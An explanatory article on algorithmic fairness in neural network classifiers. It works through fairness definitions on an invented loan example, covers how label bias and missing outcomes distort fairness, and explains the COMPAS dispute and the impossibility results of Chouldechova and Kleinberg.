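# Fairness in neural network classifiers: why it is hard to guarantee, and what has been tried

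## Neural network classifiers and the meanings of fairness

Researchers in machine learning fairness study whether automated decisions about people depend unfairly on characteristics like race, sex or age, how to measure that dependence, and how to prevent it. The field grew quickly after 2016, although researchers in educational testing had written down similar fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s. Its starting point is that a system can be accurate on average and still fail a particular group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a credit model that maximizes a lender's overall profit but refuses loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training records reflect redlining, the old practice of denying credit to whole neighborhoods.

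A protected attribute is a characteristic that should not unfairly influence decisions. Whether a system is fair with respect to a protected attribute depends on how the system makes decisions, which definition of fairness one picks, and which people one checks.

### From an input to a decision

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a loan application or a photograph, to one of several classes. A neural network does this in layers. The input arrives as a list of numbers x: income, existing debt and years in the current job for a loan application, or the brightness of every pixel for a photograph. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, and then applies a simple fixed function ρ to every entry of the result. A common choice is max(0, t), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025),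 in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, write the whole computation as a recursion, which in slightly simplified notation is

a₀ = x,  aₖ = ρ(Wₖ aₖ₋₁) for k = 1, …, n,  f(x) = aₙ

where Wₖ is the table of weights in layer k. A deep network is one with many layers. Without ρ the layers would collapse into a single multiplication, and the network could represent only very simple patterns.

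For a yes-or-no decision, the last layer produces one number z, and the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts it into a score s between 0 and 1. A lender would read the score as the estimated probability that the applicant repays, approving the loan if s is above a threshold t and refusing it otherwise. If the score equals the true probability of repayment, a threshold of 1/2 produces the fewest mistakes, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) explain in the textbook chapter *Classification*. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan should set a higher threshold.

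### What standard training minimizes

The weights start out as random numbers, so the first scores are worthless. Training improves them with past cases whose true label y the lender already knows: 1 for an applicant who repaid, 0 for one who did not. A loss function ℓ puts a price on each score. Under the usual logistic loss, the price is −ln(s) for someone who repaid and −ln(1 − s) for someone who defaulted. A score of 0.9 for a person who repaid therefore costs about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 for the same person costs about 2.30. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the weights θ that minimize the average price over the N training cases:

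(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + r(θ)

The second term, r(θ), is an optional regularizer, typically a penalty on large weights. An optimizer repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower this total.

No symbol in the formula stands for a group. If the protected attribute happens to be among the inputs, the network can use it like any other column, and the objective stays the same if someone deletes the column. Groups enter only through their numbers. Sorting the sum by group shows how, for a sample with 900 people from group A and 100 from group B:

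average loss = 0.9 × (average loss in A) + 0.1 × (average loss in B)

If group A makes up 90% of the training data and group B makes up 10%, a change in the weights that lowers the average loss in A by 0.01 and raises it in B by 0.08 still reduces the overall average loss, since 0.009 is more than 0.008. Standard training favors such changes because it minimizes only the overall loss, so any fairness it produces is a by-product.

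### The definitions, worked on two hundred applicants

Suppose a network has scored 100 loan applicants from group A and 100 from group B. To keep the arithmetic short, it gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.3, and the bank approves everyone above 0.5. Because the table is invented, it can show whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real bank rarely learns.

| Group | Score | Decision | Would repay | Would default | Total |
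|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | approve | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| A | 0.3 | refuse | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| B | 0.8 | approve | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| B | 0.3 | refuse | 18 | 42 | 60 |

G is the group, Y is the true label (1 if the person would repay), Ŷ is the decision (1 for approval) and S is the score. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that the bank approves. A group's base rate, P(Y = 1 | G), is the share of its members whose true label is positive. It is 60% in group A and 50% in group B.

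Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires that each group receive positive decisions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, so it misses the criterion by 20 percentage points. B's approval rate is two thirds of A's, which is below the four-fifths threshold that American employment regulators use as a rule of thumb and many software audits have adopted.

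Demographic parity ignores who would repay, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, count two defects that follow. A bank could choose carefully in one group and at random in the other, and pass as long as the percentages matched. And where base rates differ, the criterion rules out even a perfect classifier, which in the table would approve 60 people from A and 50 from B. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people who share the same true label:

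P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

For y = 1, the formula compares true positive rates, the share of good borrowers who get a loan. This is 48 out of 60 (80%) in group A and 32 out of 50 (64%) in group B. For y = 0, it compares false positive rates, the share of future defaulters who get a loan. This is 12 out of 40 (30%) in group A and 8 out of 50 (16%) in group B. Both rates differ between the groups, so the classifier fails both conditions. A perfect classifier would meet them even if the groups had different base rates.

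Equal opportunity keeps only the half with y = 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Hardt and colleagues reason that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, but that the bank doesn't owe equal chances to people who would default. In the table, a good borrower from group B is 16 points less likely to get the loan than a good borrower from group A. In this literature, "positive" does not always mean "favorable". In a system that predicts default or a new arrest, the positive class is the bad outcome, so a false positive is the mistake that hurts the person.

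Calibration within groups concerns the score, before any threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require that among the people in each group who receive a score s, a share s is truly positive:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

The table satisfies calibration exactly. Among people with a score of 0.8, 48 out of 60 in group A and 32 out of 40 in group B would repay, which is 80% in both groups. Among those with a score of 0.3, 12 out of 40 in group A and 18 out of 60 in group B would repay, which is 30% in both. If scores weren't calibrated, a loan officer would have a reason to interpret the same score differently for different groups. Calibration is also the fairness criterion that standard training is most likely to satisfy without being designed to. Barocas and colleagues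 trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict income from US census data. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups without any intervention. Calibration is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tried to make a model fair.

So the same scores, with one threshold for everybody, are fair by calibration but unfair by demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity. Calling a classifier fair is therefore ambiguous unless the formula is specified. The literature has dozens of formulas, though Barocas and colleagues argue that nearly all are variants of three conditions, which they call independence (demographic parity, when applied to decisions), separation (equalized odds) and sufficiency (which amounts to calibration within groups once the scores are suitably relabeled).

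Worst-group accuracy drops the demand for equality and looks only at the group for which the classifier does worst:

min over g of P(Ŷ = Y | G = g)

The bank decides correctly on 76 applicants in group A (48 approvals and 28 refusals) and on 74 in group B, so the worst-group accuracy is 74%. Making the better-served group worse off can close a gap and so satisfy a parity criterion, but it does not by itself raise worst-group accuracy. Raising worst-group accuracy can still lower accuracy for other groups, since all groups share one network. The measure also places no limit on the gap between groups, so a classifier with 74% accuracy in one group and 99% in the other has the same worst-group accuracy as the bank's.

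All of these are averages over groups, and an average can come out right while an individual has good reason to complain. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, therefore proposed individual fairness: people who are similar for the task at hand should receive similar decisions. They let the classifier M assign each person x a probability for each outcome, and require

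D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), for every pair of people x and y

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the similarity metric d says how differently the two people may be treated. The table cannot settle whether the bank satisfies this, since it holds counts and no individuals. The harder problem is that somebody has to supply d. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, left individual fairness out of their comparison of methods on image data, because a similarity function between people is hard to specify for images.

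### On the training sample, on a test sample, or guaranteed

The probabilities in each formula above are taken over some collection of people, so "this classifier satisfies equal opportunity" can mean quite different things depending on which collection is used. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for the empirical fairness gap, which anyone can compute from a sample, and the true gap, which is defined over the whole population the sample came from.

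The weakest claim is that the gap in error rates between groups is small on the training sample. A large network can fit nearly every training case, and once it makes no mistakes in any group, its error rates are trivially equal. That equality may not carry over to new cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network to tell blond from dark hair in 162,770 celebrity photographs, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. On the training photographs, accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of hair color and sex was 99.9%. On new photographs it was 41.1%, while average accuracy was 94.8%.

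A small gap on a test sample of people the network did not see in training is better evidence, but it is still an estimate, and a noisy one when groups are small. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of comparing the measured gap with a fixed cutoff, which treats a group of 10 people like a group of 10,000. They derive a confidence interval for the demographic parity gap instead. If the 200 loan applicants are a test sample, the 95% interval around the 20-point gap runs from about 6 to 34 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The same large-sample calculation gives an interval of about −1 to 33 points for the 16-point gap in equal opportunity. This interval is wider because only the 110 good borrowers count toward it, and it includes zero, so the gap could be noise. With ten times as many applicants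 and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to roughly 11 to 21 points, and chance alone would be a very unlikely explanation.

Some groups are too small for a statistical test to detect unfairness reliably. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system refuses half of all applicants, a subgroup of ten needs at least nine refusals before their test detects a disadvantage at the usual 5% level. If the system refuses 90% of all applicants, the subgroup needs at least 35 members, all of them refused. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) notes that an equalized-odds ratio of 0.85, where 1 is perfect equality, may be a serious violation on 10,000 cases but consistent with a perfectly fair classifier on 50. A test that finds no significant gap in a small group is therefore poor evidence of fairness, because the auditor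 may have had too few people to detect one.

A guarantee for a population is a mathematical statement about people nobody has measured. It is usually a statement that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of the sample, the true gap is no larger than some bound computed from that sample. Such results have long existed for prediction error, but Bastian and colleagues point out that most of them do not cover fairness. An upper bound on each group's error rate is not enough, because a fairness gap is a difference between two rates, and bounding it requires an upper bound on one group's rate and a lower bound on the other's. Much of the theory leaves out sampling error. Hardt and colleagues, for example, assume that they know the true joint distribution of decision, group and label. Their theorems are sound, but a practitioner has only a sample and needs other methods to generalize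 from it to the population.

The most demanding claim is a guarantee for every input. The condition of Dwork and colleagues is one example, since it must hold for every pair of people, with no averaging and no allowance for an unlucky sample. A proof of this condition applies to the function the network computes, so it stays valid when the mix of applicants changes, whereas a population guarantee may not. Neither kind of guarantee implies the other. A classifier can approve two groups at equal rates and still treat two nearly identical applicants arbitrarily. It can also treat similar people similarly but approve the groups at unequal rates, if the metric places the groups far apart.

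### Where a remedy can enter

Developers can try to move a classifier toward any of these criteria at three main stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by transforming the inputs so that they no longer reveal group membership. In-processing changes the training, for example by adding a fairness penalty or constraint to the average loss. Post-processing leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts its outputs, for example by giving each group its own approval threshold. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a template for documenting bias mitigation methods, adds a fourth category, intra-processing, for methods that reduce bias in a trained model while it is in use, without further training.

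## How bias in the data reaches the classifier

Whether a remedy works at any of these stages depends on what is wrong with the data. Standard training fits a network to the labels in its training records, so the score estimates the chance that someone is labeled positive. The chance that they are actually positive may be higher, and the gap may be larger in one group than in another.

### Biased labels

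Suppose a company trains a network on old assessments of job applicants. Groups A and B are equally qualified, but the assessors recorded a random 40% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified and made no mistakes in group A. Take 100 applicants from each group, each with a true 0.7 chance of being qualified. In each group, 70 are qualified, but the records list 70 as qualified in group A and only 42 in group B (0.6 × 70). A network that fits these records perfectly gives the applicants from A a score of 0.7 and those from B a score of 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, the company accepts all 100 from A and rejects all 100 from B.

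Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive a general formula for biased records. If assessors flip a share ν of a group's positive labels and nobody is missing from the data, it reduces to

recorded chance = (1 − ν) × true chance

An applicant from B therefore needs a true chance above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, to be accepted. More data would not help, because the network already reproduces the records exactly. Its scores are even calibrated within groups if the auditor checks them against the same records.

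The example assumes that the network can tell the groups apart. If the inputs contained no information about group membership and the groups were equally large, the network would give everyone in the example the average, 0.56, and accept them all. Deleting the protected attribute rarely removes that information, because other inputs usually reveal group membership.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested the effect of label bias by changing positive labels of the disadvantaged group to negative in the training data and leaving the test data unchanged. For a deep network that reads chest X-rays, flipping 20% of women's positive labels raised the gap in true positive rates from 1 to 9 percentage points, and flipping 80% raised it to 40. Sex is almost perfectly predictable from these X-rays. Given a random X-ray from a man and one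 from a woman, a classifier trained to predict sex ranked them correctly 99.8% of the time. In COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the same figure for race was 69%, and flipping every positive label of the Black defendants barely changed the gap, from 17 points to 15. The bias still did harm in datasets like COMPAS, because the true positive rate fell for both groups. The test data were random samples of the original datasets, so any bias already in those labels remained in the measurements.

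### A poor stand-in for the quantity of interest

Labels can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that extra-care programs have limited places and are meant for the patients who would benefit most, but the algorithms often predict future medical spending instead. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that Black patients were less likely to get a place than white patients with the same medical need. White patients had better access to care, so they sought more treatment and had higher costs than equally sick Black patients. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites the finding that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked for extra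 help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical center, a limit that Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledged, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The mechanism is more general. The recorded costs were correct, so cleaning the data would not have helped, and the developers had to change what the algorithm predicted.

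### Missing people and missing outcomes

Group B may also be too rare in the training data. If people from B are missing at random, the recorded chance for those who remain is still correct, but the network has fewer examples to learn from. If qualified people are more likely to be missing, the recorded chance changes. Suppose two thirds of B's qualified applicants never enter the data. Of 100 applicants with a true chance of 0.7, about 23 qualified and 30 unqualified ones remain, so the recorded chance is 0.44. The network rejects applicants like these, much as it would if assessors had flipped 40% of the labels.

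Ceccon and colleagues removed people at random and found much smaller effects than researchers usually expect. For the X-ray network, removing 80% of the women from the training data widened the gap from 1 to 3 points, and removing all of them widened it to 6. The gap did not increase significantly in most of the other datasets. The likely reason is that the best rule for one group was also the best rule for the other, so a network could learn it from one group alone. Blum and Stangl (2019) make this point about their own model in *Recovering from Biased Data*. Ceccon and colleagues' result should not carry over to groups that need different rules.

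Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that when 20% of a group's positive labels are wrong, leaving the group out of the training data can be better for that group than including it. This was true in six of their eight comparisons, but most of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs, so the finding is more a warning against adding badly labeled data than an established effect.

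Sometimes a person is in the data but their outcome is missing because an earlier decision prevented anyone from seeing it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. Similarly, a bank sees repayment only for the applicants it approved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that accuracy measured on observed outcomes may look highest where errors matter most, for example if the people denied bail would not have reoffended.

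The bank with 200 loan applicants shows how badly this can distort a fairness measure. It approved 80% of the good borrowers in group A and 64% in group B, a gap of 16 points. But an auditor who sees only approved applicants finds 48 good borrowers in A and 32 in B, all of them approved, and so measures a gap of zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to measure fairness only on accepted people, and proposes filling in the missing labels with a second model's predictions. That model also has to learn from accepted people, so its predictions are least reliable for applicants unlike anyone the bank has approved.

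In medicine, missing outcomes can turn into wrong labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) studies "disparate censorship", in which untested patients are recorded as healthy. If doctors test everyone in group A but a random 60% of group B, a patient from B with a 0.7 chance of having the disease has only a 0.42 chance (0.6 × 0.7) of being recorded as having it.

### Features that work only through group membership

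A network can also learn a bias from data in which every label is correct. *No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025) gives the example of a photo collection in which most of the blond people are women, so anything that suggests a woman's face helps to predict blond hair. Using that cue lowers the average loss, so standard training rewards it. But the cue has nothing to do with hair, and for a blond man it counts against the correct label. This is the pattern behind the 41.1% worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured on celebrity photographs.

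Researchers often study the problem with Waterbirds, a set of bird images in which the background predicts the species for most training images but not for the test images. Tan and colleagues include it in their comparison but caution that such datasets may be too simple to reflect real fairness problems. Real image datasets usually mix several sources of bias, so Tan and colleagues did not try to attribute a gap to any single source.

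### Bias amplification

A network can make predictions that are more skewed than its training data, which researchers call bias amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which concerns automated scoring of students who are learning English, measures it by subtraction:

amplification = gap between groups in the predictions − gap between groups in the labels

In the hiring example, the records list 70% of applicants from A and 42% of those from B as qualified, a gap of 28 points. The network accepts all applicants from A and none from B, a gap of 100 points, so the amplification is 72 points. Since the scores match the records exactly, the threshold alone caused this amplification by turning a moderate difference in scores into opposite decisions.

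*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) compared how often everyday objects appear with men in training photographs and in a model's predictions. Among objects already strongly associated with men in the training data, the men's share was 0.081 higher on average in the predictions, and more than 0.1 higher for keyboards and computer mice. This measure uses the training data as its baseline. As *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out, eliminating this amplification reduces bias only to the level in the data, so the 28-point gap in the hiring records would remain.

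Training can amplify bias in the data. In controlled image experiments, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the class, and that it varied greatly during training. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation. When groups differ in size and variability, a network trained on all of them can reach a stage where it is close to one that ignores features specific to the minority. The paper proves a lower bound on the additional training needed to get past that stage.

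Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, compare a shared model with separate models for each group:

ADD = (error gap between groups under one shared model) / (error gap under separate models)

If two groups have test errors of 0.10 and 0.15 with separate models, and 0.08 and 0.18 with a shared model, sharing has widened the gap between them from 0.05 to 0.10, a ratio of 2. Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for this ratio as the numbers of training cases, features and weights grow large together. The formulas show that sharing a model can widen the gap even when the groups are equally large and no feature is misleading. In their experiments, this amplification generally appeared when the model had more weights than training cases, and it grew with training time before leveling off. Smaller models generally narrowed the gap, and strong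 regularization or early stopping kept the ratio near 1.

A shared model can also help. Subramonian and colleagues trained an image network on red and green handwritten digits after flipping 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones. Separate networks for the two colors had very different error rates, while a shared network did about equally well on both because it could learn the shapes from the cleaner red digits. But these flips went in both directions, unlike the assessors' errors in the hiring example, which always counted against group B.

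The formulas describe a much simplified network, with random first-layer weights and no nonlinear step between layers, and they predict squared error rather than yes-or-no decisions. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear networks may amplify bias in other ways. For a real network, the theory suggests which settings to vary, such as network size and training time, but does not predict how large the gap will be.

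### When the best classifier can be recovered

Blum and Stangl show that a fairness constraint can restore accuracy when the data is biased, although such constraints are often thought to reduce it. They consider the classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased data, and ask when the one with the fewest errors on that data is also the most accurate on the true data.

Suppose again that 100 applicants from each group have a true chance of 0.7. Accepting those from A produces 30 recorded errors, and rejecting them produces 70. Accepting those from B produces 58 and rejecting them produces 42, because 28 qualified applicants are mislabeled. Standard training therefore accepts A and rejects B, for a total of 72 errors. Equal opportunity rules out that combination. Of the remaining choices, accepting both groups produces 88 errors and rejecting both produces 112, so the constrained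 classifier correctly accepts both.

The general result covers missing people as well as flipped labels. Let b be B's share of the population, ε the share of true labels that even the best classifier gets wrong, ν the share of B's positive labels that assessors flip, and β₊ and β₋ the shares of B's true positives and true negatives that stay in the data. Recovery succeeds if

(1 − b)(1 − 2ε) + b[(1 − ε)β₊(1 − 2ν) − εβ₋] > 0
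(1 − b)(1 − 2ε) + b[(1 − ε)β₋ − εβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition prevents the constrained classifier from rejecting everyone, and the second prevents it from accepting everyone. With ε = 0.3, ν = 0.4 and nobody missing from the data, recovery works as long as group B makes up less than about 71% of the population. Above that share, the wrong labels in B outweigh the correct ones in A. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two conditions are both necessary and sufficient in this setting, and extend the sufficiency result to cases where ε varies from person to person.

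The proof needs strong assumptions. The groups must have equal base rates, the best classifier must accept the same share of each group and make errors at the same rate in both, and the training data must be unlimited. It also assumes that someone can find the best constrained classifier, which is hard for a neural network. Most importantly, the assessors must flip labels at random among B's qualified applicants, so that the recorded positives are a representative sample of the true ones and a true positive rate measured on them is correct.

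Suppose instead that the assessors reject every qualified applicant from B who trained abroad, 40 out of 100. A network that accepts the other 60 and rejects these 40 has a recorded true positive rate of 60/60, or 100%, for B. If it also accepts every qualified applicant from A, it satisfies equal opportunity on the records, but the true rates are 100% for A and 60% for B. The share of flipped labels is the same as before, but the constraint now has no effect on the network.

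The choice of fairness constraint also matters. Blum and Stangl show that equalized odds can recover the best classifier when positive examples are missing from the data, but not when assessors mislabel positives in group B as negatives, because correct predictions for those people then count as false positives. They consider demographic parity inadequate, although Sharma and Deshpande later found exact conditions under which it succeeds.

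Another approach is to change how much each training example counts. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels are fair and that the recorded labels are as close to them as possible, given a certain amount of bias. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Under this assumption

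true chance of label y ∝ recorded chance of label y × exp(Σₖ λₖ cₖ(x, y))

where each cₖ expresses a fairness criterion and each λₖ is a number to be found. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the biased labels with matching weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, for a somewhat different mix of people. To find the λₖ, their algorithm trains a classifier, measures its unfairness, adjusts the weights and trains again until the gap closes.

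For demographic parity, the formula multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group, which is exactly how the odds change when positives go missing at random. Random flips instead change the odds by a factor that varies from person to person. Restoring a recorded chance of 0.42 to its true value of 0.7 requires multiplying the odds by about 3.2. The same factor raises another applicant's recorded chance from 0.27 to 0.54, when the true chance is 0.45, so the company would accept someone it should reject. A correction that suits one form of bias can therefore introduce errors under another, and the records may not show which form is present.

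Blum and Stangl construct a case where bias in the data leaves a group's positive rate unchanged. Group B starts with 200 qualified and 600 unqualified people. Two thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the records, and assessors mislabel half of the qualified ones. The records then show 100 positives among 400 people, which is still 25%, so a method that compares the groups' positive rates would not correct anything. Yet half of the people in the records whom the best classifier would accept now have a negative label.

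Jiang and Nachum tested their method on images of handwritten digits after changing 20% of the training labels to "2". Accuracy on correctly labeled test images rose from 88.18% with standard training to 96.16%, compared with 97.85% for a network trained on the true labels. For this result, they supplied the algorithm with the share of digits that should be twos, about 10%. An employer seldom knows what share of a group is truly qualified. Their guarantee for finite samples also assumes that the λₖ are correct, and it weakens quickly as features are added. With ten features, halving the error bound can take about 17 million times as much data.

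### Fairness measured against biased labels

An auditor usually has test labels from the same source as the training labels. To see what can happen, add to the hiring example 100 applicants from each group with a true chance of 0.3. In A the network accepts the stronger half and rejects the weaker half, with an accuracy of 70%. For B there are two classifiers to compare:

| Treatment of group B | Accuracy on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels |
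|---|---|---|
| Accept the stronger half, as in A | 62% | 70% |
| Reject everyone | 70% | 50% |

On the recorded labels, rejecting everyone from B gives equal accuracy in the two groups, and treating B like A appears to create an 8-point gap. An auditor who relied on this measure would prefer the discriminatory classifier. Checking equal opportunity would expose that classifier, because its true positive rate in B is zero on both the recorded and the true labels. Checking demographic parity would also expose it and needs no labels, though this measure has other drawbacks when base rates differ. But when the assessors' errors follow a pattern, equal opportunity measured on the recorded labels can miss a classifier that rejects only part of B, such as the one that turned away everyone who trained abroad.

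The health-cost algorithm had the same problem. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, it predicted cost equally well for Black and white patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is easy to measure and predicts the use of care well.

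Some methods test for biased labels without a correct set for comparison. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, train networks on part of the data, use them to predict labels for the rest, and count how often confident predictions differ from the existing labels in each group. They call the results proxy estimates because the networks may have systematic errors of their own. A network that has learned the assessors' bias reproduces their wrong labels, so the comparison doesn't reveal those errors. Labels from a better source are stronger evidence. In the health-cost case, a count of each patient's active chronic conditions could measure need more directly.

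## Why fairness criteria conflict with each other and with accuracy

Even if every label is correct and nobody is missing from the data, a classifier usually cannot satisfy all the fairness criteria at once, because base rates differ between groups. This problem became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

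### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS turns a defendant's questionnaire answers into a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years and counted every score above 4 as "higher risk". The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
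|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those arrested again (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated higher risk (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Researchers call this criterion predictive parity. Both sides had their numbers right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that equal error rates and predictive parity are incompatible when base rates differ.

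### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Let FPR be the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the positive predictive value. The group contains pN true positives in the sense of the labels, and the classifier flags a share 1 − FNR of them:

correctly flagged = (1 − FNR) × pN

Among everyone flagged, a share PPV is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so

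wrongly flagged = (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people whose label is negative gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from the definitions of the rates and holds for any classifier that flags someone. Suppose a classifier has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, the false positive rate must be 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In a group with a base rate of 0.2, it must be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. People with negative labels are therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though both groups have the same PPV and FNR.

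The developer could require equal false positive rates and let another metric differ between the groups. Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.05 while keeping the PPV at 0.8 raises its false negative rate from 0.2 to 0.8, so the classifier would miss most of that group's positives. Raising the second group's false positive rate to 0.20 at the same PPV is impossible, because the classifier would have to find 320% of that group's positives.

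In the COMPAS data, the identity accounts for much of the gap in false positive rates. If white defendants had had the same PPV and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%, far below the 45% for Black defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at 7 too.

The imbalance matters when a higher-risk rating leads to a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a simple rule that gives low-risk defendants the shortest permitted sentence and high-risk defendants the longest. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average sentences is the gap between the longest and shortest sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a gap of 12 months and ProPublica's figures, Black defendants who do not reoffend would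 serve on average about two and a half months more than their white counterparts.

ProPublica later reported these results in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. The headline is slightly too strong, because the imbalance in error rates is inevitable only when a score keeps predictive parity, base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. A court could instead choose equal error rates and accept that a higher-risk rating corresponds to different probabilities of reoffending in different groups.

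*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica also made a mistake in building its two-year dataset, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore unreliable. The false positive and false negative rates barely change, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. All of these figures use new arrests as the measure of new crimes, so any bias in policing carries over into them.

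### The theorem for calibrated scores

Chouldechova's identity applies once someone has set a threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for the scores themselves. They ask that scores be calibrated within each group, that people with positive labels have the same average score in both groups, and that the same hold for people with negative labels. A method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

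The proof is short. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of positives in it, so the group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people with negative labels and y the average score of people with positive labels. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p

The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation describes two different lines, which meet only at x = 0 and y = 1. This point is perfect prediction, where every negative scores 0 and every positive scores 1. If the base rates are equal, there is only one line, and any point on it works for both groups. The simplest solution gives everyone the base rate as their score, which satisfies all three conditions but does not distinguish positives from negatives.

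The bank with 200 loan applicants illustrates the general case. Its scores are calibrated, but the two groups have different base rates. Applicants who would repay have an average score of 0.70 in group A and 0.62 in group B, while those who would default average 0.45 in group A and 0.38 in group B. Adjusting the scores could close one of these gaps, but closing both would make the scores no longer calibrated.

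Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a similar reason. If a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, it approves 50% of a group with a base rate of 0.5 but only 32% of a group with a base rate of 0.2. The approval rates could match only if the classifier approved good and bad applicants at the same rate. Demographic parity can also conflict with individual fairness, since equal approval rates may require different decisions for similar people. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) discusses this conflict.

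### How much a small tolerance helps

These theorems concern exact equality, which few practitioners need. If two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.4 but the same false negative rate (0.2) and PPV (0.8), their false positive rates are 20% and 13.3%. If the PPV is instead 0.81 in the first group and 0.79 in the second, the false positive rates become 18.8% and 14.2%, and the groups differ by less than five percentage points on all three measures.

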